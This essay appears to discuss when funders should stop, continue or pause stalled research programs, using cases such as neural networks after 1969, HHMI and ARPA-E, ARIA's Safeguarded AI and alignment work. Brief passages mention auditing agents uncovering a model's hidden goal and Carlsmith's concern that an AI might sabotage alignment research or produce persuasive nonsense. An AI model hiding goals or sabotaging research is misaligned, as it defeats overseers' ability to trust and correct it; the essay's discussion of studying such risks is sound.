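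Automated auditing is an example of an idea that became testable. Evan Hubinger proposed it around 2021, in a post listed on LessWrong's *AI Auditing* page. In July 2024 someone was still asking, in a post listed on GreaterWrong's *AI Auditing* page, what progress anyone had made. A year later Marks and colleagues (2025), including Hubinger, reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that their agents could carry out audits by themselves and find a model's hidden goal. These agents were language models, and the language models of 2021 were far too weak to do this.

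The years without a result were therefore poor evidence against Hubinger's idea. The usual formulas for interpreting a lack of results assume that a program's yearly chance of success stays the same or falls over time. If an idea is waiting for better models, that chance can rise even while the program seems stalled. A funder should ask whether a stalled idea needs a new insight or only a more capable model, because in the second case it may be cheaper to stop and try again later. This reasoning is easy to abuse, since almost any alignment researcher could say that the next model will make their method work. The claim is more convincing if they say in advance which ability is missing and how they will test for it.

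Auditing results can become outdated for the same reason. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as their investigator and found that it often failed to use good tools well. They expect more capable agents may need less help, which could change the ranking of the tools. The audited models will change too, and a tool that catches poorly hidden flaws may miss flaws that are hidden better. Funders who rely on such results will have to keep paying researchers to repeat the tests on new models.

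## When to stop funding, continue or pause

Even after weighing all the evidence about a stalled program, a funder can make the mistake of stopping one that would eventually have succeeded or of paying for one that never will. Funders hear far more about the second mistake, because a program that keeps its grant has to report every year that it has not succeeded yet, while a program that loses its grant usually produces no more evidence either way.

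Suppose a funder continues 50 programs, of which 30 come to nothing, and stops 50 others, of which 10 would have succeeded. If other people revive two of those ten and succeed, the funder will learn of 30 programs it was wrong to continue but only two it was wrong to stop. The ratio will look like fifteen to one when it is really three to one, and the funder will probably become too quick to stop programs.

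### Neural networks after 1969

Neural networks are an unusual case because other people did revive the program, and their success was widely noticed. A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between simple units. In 1958 the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) announced the perceptron, an early network designed by Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell. In a computer simulation, it correctly judged whether squares were on the left or right of a field in 97 out of 100 trials. Rosenblatt told reporters that later versions would recognize people and call out their names. But the simulated perceptron could not have told squares from triangles of the same size, because it compared images only by how much they overlapped.

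In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what perceptrons cannot do. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot tell whether the number of marked points in a picture is odd or even, unless at least one of its units looks at every point. Networks with several adjustable layers can do more, but nobody had a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert had only what they called an "intuitive judgement", not a proof, that these networks were a dead end.

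Olazaran (1991) interviewed the surviving researchers and grant officials for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* and found that most neural network funding had ended before *Perceptrons*, the book usually blamed for ending it, appeared in 1969. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its grant ran out in 1966. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had already moved on to antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons, but the Office of Naval Research (ONR) had only about $40,000 to $50,000 to give at a time. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could pay hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen the rival approach, *symbolic AI*, in which programmers write explicit rules. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official, was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared.

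The fall in funding is harder to measure. Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until a new law required military research to have military uses. This is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's account, though O'Brien may have been including grants for Rosenblatt's other work, on memory in rats and planets around other stars. The number of people working in the field gives a rough idea of the decline. Minsky and Papert thought that as many as a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons. Olazaran's admittedly incomplete list of researchers who worked on neural networks and related subjects in the 1970s has twelve names, seven of them outside the United States.

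Research on neural networks had shrunk drastically but not stopped. Several of the remaining researchers worked in psychology or neuroscience, where models of networks were useful for other reasons. In 1979 two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson, organized a small meeting in California for people who didn't know they were doing similar work. A group formed there two years later, and in 1986 its members popularized backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. Today's language models are neural networks trained this way.

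Marshall Yovits, the ONR official who first funded Rosenblatt, told Olazaran that a large perceptron would have been pointless in the 1960s because the hardware did not exist. A commenter on LessWrong's *The Perceptron Controversy* argues similarly that useful networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. If they are right, it was reasonable for funders to refuse Rosenblatt a large machine.

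The worse mistake was to treat a result about single-layer networks as a judgment on all neural networks. In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert himself says that people read *Perceptrons* this way. Nobody yet knew whether networks with several layers could be trained, and a few mathematicians with modest computers could have worked on that question. Olazaran attributes the judgment largely to the growing power of symbolic AI. That seems to explain why people rejected neural networks so broadly, but the lack of a training method was also a real technical problem.

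Papert later admitted there was "some hostility" behind the book, and that he and Minsky had thought neural network research was a waste of money and effort. Their theorems were correct whatever their motives. But funders who asked them whether to support neural networks would have been asking people who were competing for the same money.

Denicoff had a theory that any funding program makes 80% or 90% of its progress within a few years. He had often heard researchers say that they would have succeeded with one more year or another million dollars. Neural networks are a spectacular exception, but he was in a good position to know how many people had made the same plea.

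### Tolerating failure and cutting projects

Funders can also learn from comparing funding rules. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biology in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds selected scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. If it does not renew a scientist's funding, it provides two more years of money while they wind down. The standard NIH grant funds a particular project, usually for three to five years, and a scientist with poor results will struggle to renew it.

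The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s. It compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, weighted so that their earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group. The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, allowing for age. This suggests that they took more risks and were not simply better scientists.

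The comparison is not an experiment, though. HHMI tries to pick people who are about to do exceptional work, and its selectors may notice promise that does not show in a publication record. It also gives more money. The study is therefore better evidence for HHMI's whole package than for tolerance of failure alone.

ARPA-E, the US government's agency for risky energy technology, manages its projects much more closely. Its program directors can change a project's milestones, budget or timeline, and they must recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Yet Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* reported that the agency had terminated only 18 of its 362 projects, or 5%, in roughly its first five years.

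In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal data and found that staff often made smaller changes to projects, especially to their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. The staff were probably identifying weaker projects, but the cuts may also have disrupted the work, and nobody can check what the projects would have achieved without them.

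These two sets of findings seem to give opposite advice because HHMI supports people and ARPA-E supports projects. An HHMI scientist can abandon a failing project without losing the grant, and so has little reason to hide the failure. An NIH grantee who admits the funded project has failed may lose their laboratory. A funder of stalled programs could copy both HHMI and ARPA-E by ending an approach quickly while promising its researchers a few more years to try another.

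In a 2024 working paper, Goldstein and Kearney also found that ARPA-E program directors tend to fund proposals on which expert reviewers disagree, and that this does not significantly reduce short-term performance. This is encouraging for programs like MIRI's, which divided its reviewers, but short-term performance is weak evidence about programs that may need decades.

### Keeping a few people on unfashionable programs

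Even if everyone agrees which program is most promising, they should not all work on it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose there are 20 researchers and two methods. If all 20 use the better method, it has a 51% chance of success. If five of them leave, it still has a 50% chance, because the last few people were adding little, and the five who left give the other method a 15% chance. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one method succeeds is

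1 − (0.50 × 0.85) = 57.5%

Each of the 20 might still say, correctly, that the first method is more likely to succeed. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can help by drawing some researchers to the less crowded method. If the people who use a successful method share the credit equally, each of the 20 researchers on the first method can expect about 2.6% of the credit, while each of the five on the second can expect 3%. But this works only if they can get funding for the second method, which they can't if a committee funds only the highest-rated proposals.

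In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two treatments, use whichever looks better, and see some of their colleagues' results. If everyone sees all the results, a run of unlucky ones can turn the whole community against the better treatment. The scientists then stop testing it and never discover their mistake. Communities whose members share less, or are more stubborn, take longer to agree but more often choose correctly. If they share little and are also very stubborn, they may fail to agree in any reasonable time.

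Zollman's example was stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused them, but in 1954 Eddy Palmer examined more than 1,000 stomach samples and found no bacteria. His result led most researchers to drop the idea for almost thirty years, even though it was correct. Palmer's study had low power because he used a stain that does not show the bacteria well. In the early 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that the bacteria were there.

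*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) narrowed Zollman's finding with further simulations. It found that sharing less helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, small experiments and little difference between the options. When evidence is plentiful, researchers do better to share everything. Stalled programs often face hard problems of this kind, since small groups work on them and most of their tests are weak.

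Keeping five researchers on a stalled program at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $1.5 million a year, or about $26 million over the 17 years between *Perceptrons* and the revival of neural networks in 1986. That would have been a bargain, but a funder in 1969 could not have known which program would recover, and keeping five researchers on each of 40 stalled programs would cost $60 million a year. The case for continued funding is strongest for programs in which a few people can still make progress without expensive equipment, and which would not fail for the same reasons as the main approach.

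### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

A funder may also stop paying for work because somebody else is likely to do it anyway. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made such a decision about Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that began in 2024. The program's director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that powerful AI could do useful work in areas such as power grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. An AI system would produce a plan or controller with a proof, and a "gatekeeper" would allow it to operate only if the proof was valid.

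The program had three parts: mathematical tools, specialized AI systems that could use the tools, and applications. ARIA had set aside £18 million for the second part and meant to give it all to one nonprofit. ARIA had already paid up to five teams to develop full proposals over three and a half months, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Applications were due October 1, 2025, and the winner would have worked from the start of 2026 until the program ended in late 2027.

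Close to that deadline, ARIA canceled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the needed abilities anyway, and that a dedicated team was therefore much less valuable. He had told colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team, but he hadn't thought of stopping the process until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"

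In the funder's comparison, the abilities were as valuable as before, but ARIA's money would no longer make them much more likely to exist in time. DeepMind, by contrast, lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders because the method had done badly in tests.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. It later also dropped its second call for applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that developers could offer powerful AI safely through a gatekeeper instead of giving everyone open access. ARIA says on its program page that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, the new director, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

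ARIA said plainly which of its assumptions turned out to be false, which few funders do. It also let the existing application projects run to their planned end. The main risk in its decision is that general models may write excellent software but still be poor at the particular job, such as stating exactly what "safe" means for a power grid. Much of Dalrymple's evidence was about software tasks. ARIA could check this by testing new models on the work it had expected the canceled team to do, and it still has time before the program ends.

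### Research speed and the deadline

The ARIA decision turned on when certain abilities would arrive. Alignment research has a deadline of the same kind, which chemistry lacks. If a program can succeed with probability p and has a hazard rate h, its chance of succeeding within T years is

p·(1 − e^(−hT))

A program with p = 0.65 and h = 0.02 has about a 6% chance of succeeding in the next five years. Under the earlier formula for silence, a funder who began at 80% would reach this p after 38 years without success. If AI labor made the work ten times faster, h would rise to 0.2 and the five-year chance to about 41%. No speed-up could raise that chance above 65%, because faster work does not make an unworkable program workable.

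But AI labor also speeds up the development of more powerful AI, which brings the deadline closer.

| Speed of the research | Years until the deadline | Chance of success in time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 6% |
| Normal | 10 | 12% |
| Ten times faster | 5 | 41% |
| Ten times faster | 2.5 | 26% |
| Ten times faster | 0.5 | 6% |
| Ten times faster | 10 | 56% |

If alignment research and AI development both go ten times faster, a five-year deadline shrinks to six months and the chance stays at 6%. An alignment program benefits from AI only to the extent that AI speeds up its research more than it speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

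AI already saves a lot of time on some tasks. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. In alignment research, Wen and colleagues' AI agents did far better in five days than two human researchers had in seven. However, another of the agents' methods gave no clear gain on a much larger model.

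Both tasks had a clear target, since one was to match an existing toolkit and the other was to raise a score. Many alignment questions have no such target, so these results do not show that AI would make a whole program ten times faster. A program's speed-up will depend on how its researchers spend their time.

A funder can also support efforts to delay the deadline, such as MIRI's campaign for a halt. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, considers restraint in developing more capable AI extremely important, because human researchers are slow and scarce and may otherwise run out of time. But he worries that much restraint, such as a sustained global pause, will be hard to achieve.

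The formula implies that an extra 90 days might raise the example program's chance of success by about 0.3 percentage points at normal speed, and by about 1.2 points if the research is going ten times faster. Delay is therefore more valuable when researchers can use AI labor during it, at least until the program is close to finished. Ninety days still add little, but a delay of several years could matter more than any gain a funder could get from choosing better projects.

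### Which stalled programs could use AI labor

Carlsmith argues that AI can most safely speed up work that people can check by experiments or formal methods. He is less optimistic about conceptual work, which people check mainly by thinking about it. Experts already disagree about which human conceptual research is good, and an AI system rewarded for convincing them might produce impressive nonsense. A system with aims of its own might sabotage the research. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will first do a lot of checkable work, including research on better ways to check conceptual work.

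On this view, debate should benefit a good deal. AI systems could look for a more efficient way to build the estimator in prover–estimator debate, and a computer could check the proof. Such a check would probably also have exposed the error in the protocol's first published theorem. Agent foundations would benefit more in some areas than in others. Logical induction consisted of definitions and proofs, but researchers still lack an agreed definition of good reasoning about what would happen if an agent acted differently. AI systems can propose definitions quickly, but people would still have to judge which ones capture what matters.

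Laboratory work is harder to speed up. QT45 took 72 days to copy a tiny fraction of its templates, and a better AI system would not speed up the reaction in the ice. If a program spends half its time waiting for reactions, making everything else ten times faster would less than double its overall speed. The five-year chance in the example would then be about 11% instead of 41%. AI could still help chemists choose better experiments, which would help more than analyzing the results sooner.

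The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, has gone further than most in stating its hopes as exact mathematics. Its researchers want to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so that developers can estimate the risk of dangerous behavior too rare to show up in tests. They suspect that if a system reliably avoids something that should happen by chance, there is a reason that someone could write down and check. Eric Neyman of ARC stated a version of this idea for simple circuits in *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025).

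Take a circuit that turns each string of 30 bits into a different string of 30 bits. About a million of the possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit is random, about one in 1,024 of those inputs should give an output that also ends in ten zeros, which makes roughly 1,000 cases. The chance that there are none at all is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with no such cases almost certainly has some structure that prevents them. The conjecture says that, for circuits of this kind of any size, there is a fast checking program with two properties:

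- For every circuit with no such cases, there is a fairly short explanation that the program accepts.
- For at least 99% of random circuits, the program accepts no explanation whatever.

The second property stops the program from accepting everything. It is weaker than requiring a proof, because the program may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits.

This is a good problem to give to AI systems because a computer can check any proof they find, so nobody has to judge whether the argument sounds convincing. A disproof would be much harder to find. The conjecture would be true if every true statement of the form "no input does this" had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, because the program could check those proofs. Disproving the conjecture would therefore also settle whether NP equals coNP, a central question in complexity theory, so a funder should not take the absence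 of a disproof as support for the conjecture.

A proof of the conjecture would remove one reason to think that ARC's aim is impossible, and researchers might learn from its details what an explanation of a network should look like. It would not give developers a usable method, though. The checking program might be too slow in practice, as the algorithm for logical induction was, and a language model is very different from a small circuit. The conjecture also keeps its value if ARC's staff move to other work, because any mathematician can understand it.

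### How to pause a program

If AI labor will soon make a program much faster, a funder might stop paying people now and restart later. Suppose the program in the example has five years until its deadline, and AI will make the work ten times faster after three years. If people work on it throughout, it gets the equivalent of 23 years of normal work and has a 24% chance of success. If the funder pauses it for three years and then restarts at full speed, the chance is 21%. If the new team needs a year to learn what the old one knew, the chance falls to 12%, so most of the loss comes from the slow restart.

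A funder who pauses a program should therefore pay for a written record before the researchers leave. It should cover what they tried, which attempts failed and why they think so, and include their data and code. Rosenblatt spent his last years on Tobermory, a perceptron that filled a large room at Cornell and that he hoped would see, hear and speak. Less than twenty years later, Olazaran found the information about it "deeply buried" and had to rely on interviews and letters. If a program's results are too dangerous to publish, as MIRI feared its own might be, the researchers can leave the record with someone they trust.

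The researchers should also state the remaining problems precisely enough that an outsider, or an AI system, could tell whether a proposed solution works. Mathis and Smith's origin-of-life example could serve as a model. They ask for a population of self-replicating molecules that gets past Eigen's limit on sequence length. A standing prize for reaching such a goal would keep a paused program open cheaply because the funder pays nothing until someone wins, although it does not support anyone in the meantime.

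A funder who pauses a program needs a condition for restarting it and someone who will check that condition on a fixed date. The condition might be that AI systems can prove theorems of a certain difficulty, or that there is a plausible way to get an ingredient the program lacks. If no date is set, the pause can easily become permanent without anyone having to justify ending the program.

The wording of the condition for restarting also matters. In 1969 Minsky and Papert acknowledged that somebody might discover "some powerful convergence theorem" for networks with several layers, meaning a proof that training would reach a solution. Backpropagation had no such guarantee but often worked anyway, and in 1986 its developers showed small networks learning to tell whether the number of marked points was odd or even. A funder waiting for any network that could learn that task would have known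 to restart, but would have missed the revival if the condition had been the theorem.
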